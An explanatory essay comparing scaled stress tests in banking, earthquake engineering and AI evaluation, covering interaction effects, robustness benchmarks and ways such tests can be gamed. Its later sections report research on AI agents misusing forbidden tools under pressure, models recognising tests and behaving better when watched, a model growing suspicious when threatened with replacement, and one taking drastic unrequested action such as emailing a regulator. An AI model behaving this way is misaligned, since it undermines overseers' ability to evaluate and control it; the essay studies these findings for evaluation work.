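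| Stressor | Harsher run | Milder run | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit growth | −0.99 | +0.90 | −0.043 |
| Credit losses | −1.21 | +1.13 | −0.036 |
| Income | −1.72 | +1.55 | −0.085 |
| Sum of the three | −3.92 | +3.58 | −0.164 |
| All three together | −4.34 | +3.33 | −0.505 |

If the shocks simply added up, the last two rows would be identical. The combined loss is only about a tenth larger than the sum of the separate losses, but H is three times as large. H is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest interaction between the shocks can account for most of it. For Bank 2, the separate values of H add up to −0.478, while the combined value is −2.035.

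The combined H is more negative than the sum of the three separate H values for all 12 banks, and at least twice as large in magnitude for nine of them. Bank 11 looks almost perfectly robust to each stressor alone, with an H of +0.009 for credit losses, 0.000 for income and −0.049 for credit growth, but its combined H is −0.212. For Bank 6, H is −0.144 for income alone and −0.162 for all three stressors together, so a supervisor who tested only income would have missed very little.

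### Why shocks do more damage together

The simplest response curve with two stressors that can show this is a quadratic:

f(x, y) = c − ax − by − px² − qy² − rxy

Here x and y are the number of steps each stressor has moved from the central scenario, and c is the bank's capital in that scenario. Moving x alone by one step in each direction gives H = −p, and moving y alone gives H = −q. Moving both together gives H = −(p + q + r). The extra r comes from the cross term, rxy, which is zero whenever either stressor stays at its central value, so runs that change one stressor at a time cannot measure r, however many are done.

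Three stressors have three cross terms, which for Bank 1 contribute −0.341, about two thirds of the combined H. If the response were quadratic, doubling the steps would multiply H by four. For Bank 1 that predicts −2.02, close to the model's −2.147. The quadratic fits Bank 2 less well, predicting −8.1 where the model gives −12.3, so the damage there grows even faster than a quadratic would suggest.

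Cross terms often come from multiplication. A bank's loan losses are the amount it has lent times the share that goes bad. If it has lent 100 and 2 percent goes bad, it loses 2. Losses rise in a straight line if only lending or only the loss rate grows, so H is zero for each stressor alone. But if lending rises to 110 and the loss rate to 3 percent, the bank loses 3.3, and if lending falls to 90 and the loss rate to 1 percent, it loses 0.9. The average of those two losses is 2.1, which is more than the original 2.

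The combined H, however, is best suited to stressors that tend to get worse together. It compares a case in which everything gets worse with a case in which everything gets better. If the stressors vary independently, mixed cases are just as likely, such as higher credit losses with higher income. The cross terms then cancel out, and the average damage is what the separate tests predict. In a recession, credit losses tend to rise as income falls, so the combined value is more realistic for banks. Among the stressors for an AI model, a tight deadline and an impatient manager probably often occur together, but there is no obvious reason for long documents to contain more typing errors per page.

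The number of combinations to test grows quickly, and ten stressors already form 45 pairs. Measuring one pair takes four runs: one with neither stressor raised, one with each raised alone, and one with both raised. Moving all ten together takes only two runs besides the central one, but the result would not show which pair caused the damage, and cross terms with opposite signs could offset each other.

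### Do AI models rank alike across stressors?

An evaluator could skip much of this work if models that withstood one stressor also withstood the others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, provide some of the best evidence on this. They took questions from eight well-known benchmarks and altered them in 15 ways that should not affect the answer. The alterations fall into four groups:

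- word-level damage, such as typos, missing small words or extra spaces
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question
- additions, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases

An AI judge checked whether the questions still made sense in 2,400 examples of the four riskiest alterations. It found only five in which the change had removed or altered crucial information.

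The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, on average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, under the most damaging alteration in each group. Newer models now outperform all eight.

| Model | Word-level damage | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
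| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 is the most robust of the eight models to padding, the second least robust to word-level damage and the least robust to paraphrases. It ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better in normal use. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the losses from word-level damage and from padding is only 0.29, and between padding and paraphrases it is −0.48. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but no stressor in this table can safely be used in place of the others.

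The same stressor can also affect different tasks very differently. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 45 points on GSM8K, the school maths problems, but by only 7 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Word-level damage lowered its score by 15 points on the maths and by 36 on the programming, from 37 percent to less than 1. The models often copied the damaged words into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

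Most of Brittlebench is a fixed suite that applies each alteration at one strength. The typo setting gives every word a 50 percent chance of an error, while the padding adds five characters at each end. Nobody knows whether these strengths are comparable, so the table can't establish that padding is worse than typos in general. Romanou and colleagues did vary the strength for two of the models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos and dropped more sharply when they added many quotation marks, while extra spaces and blank lines often made little difference. The shape of the response curve therefore also depends on the stressor.

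They also applied pairs of alterations to Qwen3-8B, and the worst pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than any single alteration did. The order of the alterations mattered, which is better evidence of a cross term than the size of the drop, since a simple sum would be the same in either order. The drop alone doesn't prove there is a cross term, because two alterations that lower accuracy by 20 and 25 points separately would lower it by 45 together if their effects simply added.

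Pressure on agents seems to follow a similar pattern. The six kinds in PropensityBench are deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of more power, and cues about whether anyone is evaluating it. Sehwag and colleagues found that all six increased misuse of the forbidden tool, but model families differed in which kinds they were sensitive to. A test using only deadlines could therefore rank the models differently from one using only financial losses.

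PropensityBench never combines two of its six stressors, so it can't measure how they interact. But each run contains another stressor, because the messages come from increasingly senior people as the pressure rises, which Sehwag and colleagues describe as a separate, additional pressure. Urgency and authority therefore increase together, and any curvature in the results includes their cross term.

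### Does the ordinary score already predict robustness?

There is an older argument that separate robustness tests add little. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images and on images from a different source. After they rescaled the accuracies, the results for many pairs of datasets fell close to a line, so models that scored better on the ordinary images usually scored better on the unfamiliar ones too. Exceptions included a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

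Brittlebench offers a rough test of this idea on language models. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models before and after each alteration. When the prompts contained no solved examples, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.63 for added blank lines to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. With solved examples, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. A single alteration changed the ranking in 63 percent of cases, but this figure overstates how much the rankings changed, because it counts even a swap between two neighbouring models, which would leave the correlation at 0.94.

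The average scores of all eight models support Miller's view surprisingly well for typos. The ranking changes only in that Claude Opus 4.5 overtakes Qwen3-32B, which gives a correlation of 0.98. But the models' original scores range from 43 to 82 percent, a range so wide that even a large loss may not change a model's rank.

The ordinary score is a much worse guide to models with similar scores, and buyers are most likely to be choosing between such models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B scored 78.6 and 78.5 percent on the original questions, but 76.8 and 62.0 percent when the questions were put in quotation marks. The argument also seems to apply less to behaviour than to accuracy, since a model's popularity on Chatbot Arena had almost no relation to its misuse rate in PropensityBench.

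### Shaking a building until it collapses

Earthquake engineers have more experience with scaled tests than AI evaluators do. *Incremental Dynamic Analysis* (Vamvatsikos and Cornell, 2002) sets out a common framework for one such method. An engineer applies the recording of a real earthquake to a computer model of a building, then repeats the simulation with the shaking scaled to different strengths. The engineer can continue until the simulated building collapses.

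*The Incremental Dynamic Analysis and Its Application to Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering* works through an example using a nine-storey steel frame designed for Los Angeles. The dose is spectral acceleration, which measures how strongly the shaking would affect a simple structure that sways at the same natural rate as the building. It is expressed in g, the acceleration due to gravity. The outcome is the largest sideways shift of any floor relative to the one below, as a percentage of the storey's height.

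One of the recordings produced a response curve on which a three-dose test would fail. The shift grew linearly at first, then slightly faster from 0.3 g. It stayed at about 3 percent between 0.35 and 0.55 g, then grew faster and faster until the building collapsed at 0.81 g. An engineer who tested only 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 g would have found an H of about zero and no increase in damage.

Other recordings gave very different curves, so Vamvatsikos and Cornell used 20 of them, with about ten runs each. The building's median collapse point was 1.06 g, but 16 percent of the recordings caused collapse at or below 0.74 g, and another 16 percent had still not caused it at 1.49 g. One recording could easily make the building look twice as strong as another did. A single number for the dose leaves out other properties of an earthquake, such as how long it lasts and how its energy is spread over fast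 and slow vibrations.

For buildings of medium height, 10 to 20 recordings are usually enough if the engineer measures the dose well. Engineers prefer measures for which recordings at the same dose give similar results, which is one reason they use spectral acceleration. AI evaluators could choose their measures in the same way. If a model's accuracy varies widely between documents of 30 pages but hardly at all between documents with 30 relevant facts, the number of facts is the better measure.

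A single document or a single story about an angry manager has the same limitation as a single recording. If a model fails when an evaluator lengthens the document or makes the story more threatening, the cause could be the added length or threat, or it could be something peculiar to that text. PropensityBench reduces this problem by using 979 scenarios.

### A small earthquake turned up is not a large one

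Scaling an earthquake recording changes only its strength, whereas real strong shaking differs from weak shaking in other ways too. *Does amplitude scaling of ground motion records result in biased nonlinear structural drift responses?* (Luco and Bazzurro, 2007) reports that some experts allowed no scaling, while others accepted multiplying a recording by ten or more. Luco and Bazzurro found that scaling can bias the results, mostly because scaled and natural recordings contain different mixtures of fast and slow vibrations.

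Suppose that a building sways once every 0.8 seconds, and that an earthquake shakes it three times as hard as usual at that rate. Such shaking is rare, and it would be even rarer for it to be three times as strong at every other rate too. A natural recording of this strength therefore tends to have a peak at 0.8 seconds, whereas an ordinary recording multiplied by three has too much energy at other rates. The excess matters because a damaged building sways more slowly than an intact one, so slower vibrations that were harmless at first can start to affect it.

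Baker and Cornell (2006), in *Spectral shape, epsilon and record selection*, calculated what kind of earthquake would cause shaking of various strengths at a site in Van Nuys, California:

| Strength of shaking | Average magnitude | Average distance | Standard deviations above the predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 6.3 | 58 km | 0.0 |
| 0.8 g | 6.4 | 18 km | 1.5 |
| 2.4 g | 6.5 | 10 km | 2.4 |

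The strongest shaking comes from earthquakes that are closer, rather than much bigger, and that are also unusually strong at the building's natural frequency for their size and distance. Baker and Cornell therefore recommend choosing new recordings for each strength of shaking.

*Measuring Bias in Structural Response Caused by Ground Motion Scaling* (Baker, 2007) proposed a simple test for the bias. An engineer scales a set of recordings to the same strength and plots the damage from each against its scaling factor. If scaling introduces no bias, the plot should be flat.

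Baker applied this to a model of a seven-storey concrete building at six strengths, with 40 recordings for each. When he chose recordings at random, or by magnitude and distance, he found a significant slope at most strengths. Recordings that needed more scaling up caused too much damage, so the building looked weaker than it was. When he chose recordings with the right peak, he found no significant slope at any strength.

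Iervolino and Cornell had earlier found that concern about scaling might not be justified within the limits they tested. Baker attributes this to their scaling about as many recordings down as up, so that the errors cancelled out. That cancellation does not help an engineer who wants to know when a building will collapse, because finding out usually requires scaling up. The 2014 paper *Bias assessment in Incremental Dynamic Analysis due to record scaling* notes that critics object to incremental dynamic analysis because it often requires unrealistic multipliers.

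A compromise is to replace the recordings gradually as the shaking gets stronger. Lin and Baker (2013), in *Introducing Adaptive Incremental Dynamic Analysis*, tried this on a 20-storey building at seven strengths of shaking. Choosing 40 new recordings at each strength would have required 280, but they needed only 76 because they reused many. Their results were close to those from new recordings at every strength, while a version closer to ordinary scaling again predicted more damage.

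Extreme prompts for AI models probably have the same problem. An evaluator can increase the pressure in a message by repeating "urgent" 40 times or setting a deadline of one second, but nobody writes like that in a real emergency. A real message might be shorter, give a plausible reason and mention other people who are waiting. If the model behaves oddly, it may be reacting to how strange the prompt is rather than to the pressure. HumanEval may be an example, since few programmers would ask for help with code containing randomly split words.

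The direction of the error is also harder to predict for AI models than for buildings. A strange prompt might confuse a model and make it look more brittle than it is, or it might help the model detect the test and behave better than usual.

Baker's test should work for AI models with little change. To check a test of document length, an evaluator could compare a model's performance on real 40-page documents with its performance on 10- and 20-page documents padded to 40 pages, using equally difficult questions. If the model does worse the more padding a document contains, the scaled test is measuring the effect of padding as well as length. To check a test of pressure, the evaluator would need messages from real emergencies, which are harder to find.

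### Starting from the failure

All these methods require the tester to choose the stressors first. A reverse stress test instead starts with a failure and searches for the shocks that could cause it. In its 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank asked each of about 110 banks to identify geopolitical events that could lower its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. A bank with many loans near a conflict might choose a war, while another might choose sanctions or a cyberattack.

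Searching backwards can find combinations of stressors that separate tests would miss. Suppose a bank's capital is 10 − 2x − 2y − xy, where x and y are the doses of two stressors. Either stressor alone has to reach 5 to use up the capital, and each has an H of zero. But the bank also runs out of capital if both reach about 1.74. Without the xy term, both would have to reach 2.5. A tester who raised each stressor to 4 in turn would see the bank survive, and might wrongly conclude that it could cope with both at 2.

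The same approach is easier to automate for AI models, because an evaluator can run thousands of attempts on identical copies. The evaluator might define the failure as an agent deleting a customer's records, then have a program search for a combination of deadlines, document lengths and conflicting instructions that causes it. The evaluator could then raise all the stressors in that combination together from their normal levels and plot the response curve. The H from that test would include the cross terms.

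Each bank in the European exercise searched for its own scenario, so the results can't be used to rank the banks as results from a common scenario could. An automatic search may return combinations that would never occur in practice, just as a scaled-up recording may not resemble any real earthquake, so someone has to judge whether the scenario is plausible. A search that finds no failure may simply have missed the scenarios that would cause one.

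## Can a scaled test be gamed as well?

H is harder to game than a benchmark score in one respect. Its formula subtracts the central result, so a developer who raises only that result makes the model look more fragile. Suppose a developer knows that a benchmark uses 20-page documents and trains the invented model B on such documents until its accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent. If the model still answers 83 percent of questions correctly at 10 pages and 62 percent at 30, H drops from −7.5 to −17.5.

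To do well on a scaled test, a model has to keep performing well over a range of doses, and the tester doesn't have to disclose where the range ends. For puzzles and similar tasks, a program can also generate new items at any dose, so there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. Both features make the test harder to game, but a developer can still bring H to zero without making the model more robust.

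### Three ways to straighten the curve

The table shows model B's accuracy before and after three different changes. The test uses documents of 10, 20 and 30 pages.

| Model B | 10 pages | 20 pages | 30 pages | 40 pages (untested) | H at 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 80% | 62% | 30% | −7.5 |
| Cliff moved beyond the test | 83% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 0 |
| Worse on shorter documents | 66% | 64% | 62% | 30% | 0 |
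| Trained on the test's padding | 83% | 81% | 79% | 77% | 0 |

A developer could move the point where performance drops sharply by tuning the model for documents of up to 30 pages and having the software ignore everything after page 32. People with shorter documents would benefit, but anyone with a 40-page document would be worse off than before. This resembles the trader who takes a risk just beyond the regulator's threshold. A single run at 40 pages would reveal the failure.

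Making the model worse on shorter documents also produces a straight line, although the model has not improved at any length. The developer would have to lower the 20-page score, because lowering only the 10-page score would make H more negative. But many other measures of robustness compare performance with and without stress, and lowering the unstressed score is enough to improve those. Few developers would do this deliberately, since anyone who looked at the scores would notice, but training that makes a model steadier can lower its unstressed score by accident.

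The problem in the last row is harder to detect. Suppose the tester lengthens short documents by inserting irrelevant company reports, and the model learns to skip them. It can then handle 40 pages because only a few matter, but its accuracy is still 30 percent on a 40-page contract in which every page matters. Testing with a different kind of long document will reveal the problem, but adding more doses won't.

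### Training on distorted images

Researchers in image recognition have dealt with this last problem for years. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of photographs at five severities each. ImageNet-C is therefore a collection of scaled tests, but its main score averages over the severities, which discards the shape of the curve.

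Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, and to say so if they did. They also proposed a relative score that counts only how much a model's errors increase under corruption. By the main score, ResNet-50 was clearly better than the older network AlexNet, with errors on corrupted images averaging 77 percent of AlexNet's. But the relative scores suggested that robustness had declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet. AlexNet got 43.5 percent of clean images wrong, compared with 23.9 percent for ResNet-50, so it had less accuracy to lose.

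Developers can easily follow the rule against training on the corruptions without achieving its purpose. They often distort training images in other ways to make a model more robust. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained some models on overlaid, shifted copies of images. These models were not trained on motion blur, but they became much better at recognising blurred images, while models trained on colour changes did not. The shifted copies helped because they look similar to motion blur.

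Mintun and colleagues tested how far such gains extend by building ten new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C. They chose the new set to be about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinarily trained model. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
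| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix combines many distortions. The two score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on distorted training images, and these did about as well on the new corruptions as on the old ones.

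A model may benefit from slight exposure to a distortion in training. In another experiment, models did well on one type of noise even when only a tiny share of their training images contained something like it. Huge collections of web images already include many blurred and compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer presents anything unfamiliar to models trained on such collections, and they found that these models' scores on it had levelled off.

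Li, Klein and colleagues replaced it with six more artificial distortions, again at five strengths. One rebuilds each photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. When they trained a model on these exact distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on the mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on the stickers. The gains were especially large at the higher strengths, and accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed. They did this only to show that the distorted images were still recognisable, but the result also shows that training on a stressor can greatly raise the response curve at the stressor's highest strengths.

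### When accuracy stays too high

Increasing the dose can also reveal a faulty test. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, usually by calculating which pixel changes will make a model misclassify it. Researchers who propose a defence often report its accuracy against changes of one standard size.

Some defences do well only because they interfere with the attacker's calculation. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. If a defence hides the gradient, the harmful changes still exist, but these attacks can't find them, though another kind of attack might.

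*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, recommends that researchers check their attack by increasing the permitted change until the attack always succeeds. If the attacker may change every pixel by half the brightness scale, any image can become the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still better than guessing, the attack is faulty, and the result at the standard size can't be trusted either.

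The following invented results are for a model that sorts images into ten equally common categories. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a pixel | Genuine defence | Defence that hides the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45% | 60% |
| 68 | 10% | 57% |
| 128 | 10% | 54% |

At the standard size of 8, the defence that hides the gradient looks better. Its H is zero, so the indicator doesn't flag a problem either. The evidence against it is its 54 percent accuracy in the last row, where the attacker could have made all the images identical and so reduced accuracy to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The scaled test works here because the researcher knows that accuracy has to fall to 10 percent by the end of the curve.

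A defence that passes this check may still be weaker than it looks. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a model that passed, as its accuracy fell to zero when the changes reached a size of 16. But its measured accuracy against changes of a fixed size fell from 48.7 to 42.3 percent when the attacker searched for 200 steps instead of five. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check on their list. They also advise against testing a model only with the attacks used to train it.

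A bank supervisor could apply the same idea by simulating a recession so extreme that no bank could survive it. If the simulated banks still had plenty of capital, the supervisor would know that the model was wrong, which is close to what David Aikman suspects of existing models. An AI evaluator could replace every character in a question with a random one. A model that still answered correctly more often than chance would have to be getting the answer from something other than the question, such as the wording of the options.

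### Does the training carry over in language models?

Language models can train on altered prompts in much the same way. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned small programming models on prompts with altered characters, words or sentences, or a mixture of all three. They then tested each version on every kind of alteration. For one of the models, StarCoderBase-1B, these are the percentages of programming problems solved:

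| Fine-tuned on | Unaltered prompts | Altered characters | Altered words | Altered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Altered characters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Altered words | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Altered sentences | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| Mixture | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on altered characters helped the model a little with altered characters, but left it worse at handling altered words and sentences than training on clean prompts did. The model trained on the mixture did best overall on altered prompts, but its training included every kind of alteration in the test, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

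Training on altered words is a real example of a curve that got flatter because the model got worse. Liu and colleagues measure a model's robustness by the share of its clean score that it loses under stress. When prompts contained altered words, a model trained on clean prompts lost 13.6 percent and one trained on altered words lost only 3.5 percent, so the second is much more robust by that measure. But it solved fewer of the problems with altered words, 16.5 percent compared with 18.4, and its loss was small mainly because it had become worse at the clean prompts. A programmer would be better off with the first model for either kind of prompt.

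Liu and colleagues tested six models, one of them a second copy at a different numerical precision. Across all six, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself rather than from training on altered prompts. The average score on mixed alterations rose from 6.2 percent to 26.3 percent after fine-tuning on clean prompts, and to 26.8 percent when the models were fine-tuned on the mixture instead.

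This evidence is limited. The benchmark has 161 problems, so each is worth about 0.6 percentage points, and some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may generalise better from their training. Still, as in image recognition, training on one kind of stress did not reliably help with others.

### When the extreme doses look like a test

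A scaled test can also mislead when the developer isn't trying to game it. If a model is more likely to recognise a test when the situation is extreme, and behaves better when it recognises one, the curve will overstate how well the model behaves in extreme situations.

Consider an invented agent that breaks a rule more and more often as pressure increases, but never when it recognises a test:

| Pressure | Misuse in real use | Chance of recognising the test | Misuse in the test |
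|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Moderate | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Severe | 35% | 80% | 7% |
| H | +5 | | −3.25 |

The agent is fragile in real use, judging by the sign of H for misuse, but looks antifragile in the test. If the agent had recognised the test 40 percent of the time at every level, the measured rates would have been 3, 9 and 21 percent and H would have been +3, which is too low but has the right sign. Recognition therefore distorts a scaled test most when it rises with the dose.

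There is some evidence that it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute tested whether models acting as research assistants would sabotage safety research. They imitated a real programming tool so closely that, on ordinary tasks, even the best model was right only 62 percent of the time when distinguishing the simulation from real use, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning. They also mentioned testing more often in safety-related research than in general research. Claude Opus 4.5 generally became more suspicious when the research threatened to replace it.

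Souly and colleagues think models may inevitably recognize a test from the task itself, since few real users put a model in such a situation. They add that this may not matter if the same situation occurs in real use, because the model would probably suspect a test there too. That argument applies to a plausible emergency, but not to a dose so extreme that nobody would ever encounter it.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that increased the realism of a test in stages. One AI model played the user and simulated the tools for the model being tested. A copy of the tested model criticised each simulated message, and the simulator revised it to look more like real use. At the highest setting, four drafts of every message went through two rounds of criticism, and the most realistic draft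 was used.

The researchers then showed the tested model a simulated conversation next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulation half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing the simulation rose from 10 to 26 percent, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1 to 6 percent. A model looking for signs of a test could therefore still easily recognise the most realistic ones.

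More realism also changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse overall, sometimes going along with harm hidden in routine work after refusing more obvious requests. GPT-5.5 behaved better. In the original tests, it had sometimes taken drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. These three conditions never occurred together in the realistic tests.

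This makes it hard to separate the effect of a model recognising the test from the effect of the dose. As the tests became more realistic, they also became less blunt, more gradual and further removed from the behaviour they were supposed to test. An evaluator who makes severe pressure more believable may therefore also reduce it.

An evaluator could at least plot how often the model recognizes the test at each dose, alongside the rate of misuse. No one seems to have published such a curve for a test like PropensityBench. The curve would have to show a range at each dose, because neither of the usual measurements is exact. Counting how often a model mentions a test misses the cases where it recognizes the test without saying so. Asking the model directly probably gives too high a figure because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the model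 may not have noticed the test while doing the task.

### Random, secret and more extreme stressors

A tester who chooses stressors at random makes it riskier to train for only a few of them. If the tester draws two from a known list of ten, a developer who has trained on three has about a 7 percent chance of having covered both. The developer could train on all ten, but such broad training is more likely to make the model genuinely robust. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, methods that used a wide variety of distortions tended to keep more of their gains on unfamiliar ones.

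The drawback is that a model's result depends partly on luck. In the Brittlebench results, GPT-5 looked more robust than Qwen3-8B to padding but less robust to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that such changes to the prompt can account for up to half of the variation in whether a model's answers are correct. Using the same draw for all models keeps the comparison fair, but a new draw the following year makes it hard to tell whether models have improved.

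Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed their corruptions partly to avoid "moving goal posts", whereas Jin and Lee argue that a fixed test leaves a system unprepared for new kinds of stress. A tester could partly address both concerns by keeping a few stressors the same every year and replacing the rest. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest holding back some types of corruption for a final test, just as researchers hold back some images.

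Held-back stressors work only while they stay secret, which makes the test as hard for outsiders to check as a secret bank model. A developer who obtained PropensityBench's 72 fixed pressure messages for each scenario could train on them directly. Even if the messages stay secret, a general description of the test might be enough to game it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed got better safety scores, without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

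Testing beyond the published range is a good way to find a sharp drop in performance that a developer has moved outside it, but it stops being useful once the task becomes impossible. *SwordBench* (2026), another set of image tests, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object completely, so failing there doesn't show that a model is brittle. To check whether their own distortions were too strong, Li, Klein and colleagues had 19 people classify the images in 11,400 trials. People beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, so that version was still possible. Such comparisons take time and money, and for some tasks nobody knows how well a person should do.

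Outside testers have less reason than the developer to make a model look good, and they may have material that the developer has never seen. Souly and colleagues, for instance, compared their simulations with records of their own staff's work. But outsiders depend on developers for access, which can make their comparisons between models unfair. Souly's team could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. They never saw GPT-5 mention a test, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent of cases when it used reasoning. GPT-5 may have been less suspicious, or its suspicions may have been in the reasoning that the testers couldn't read.
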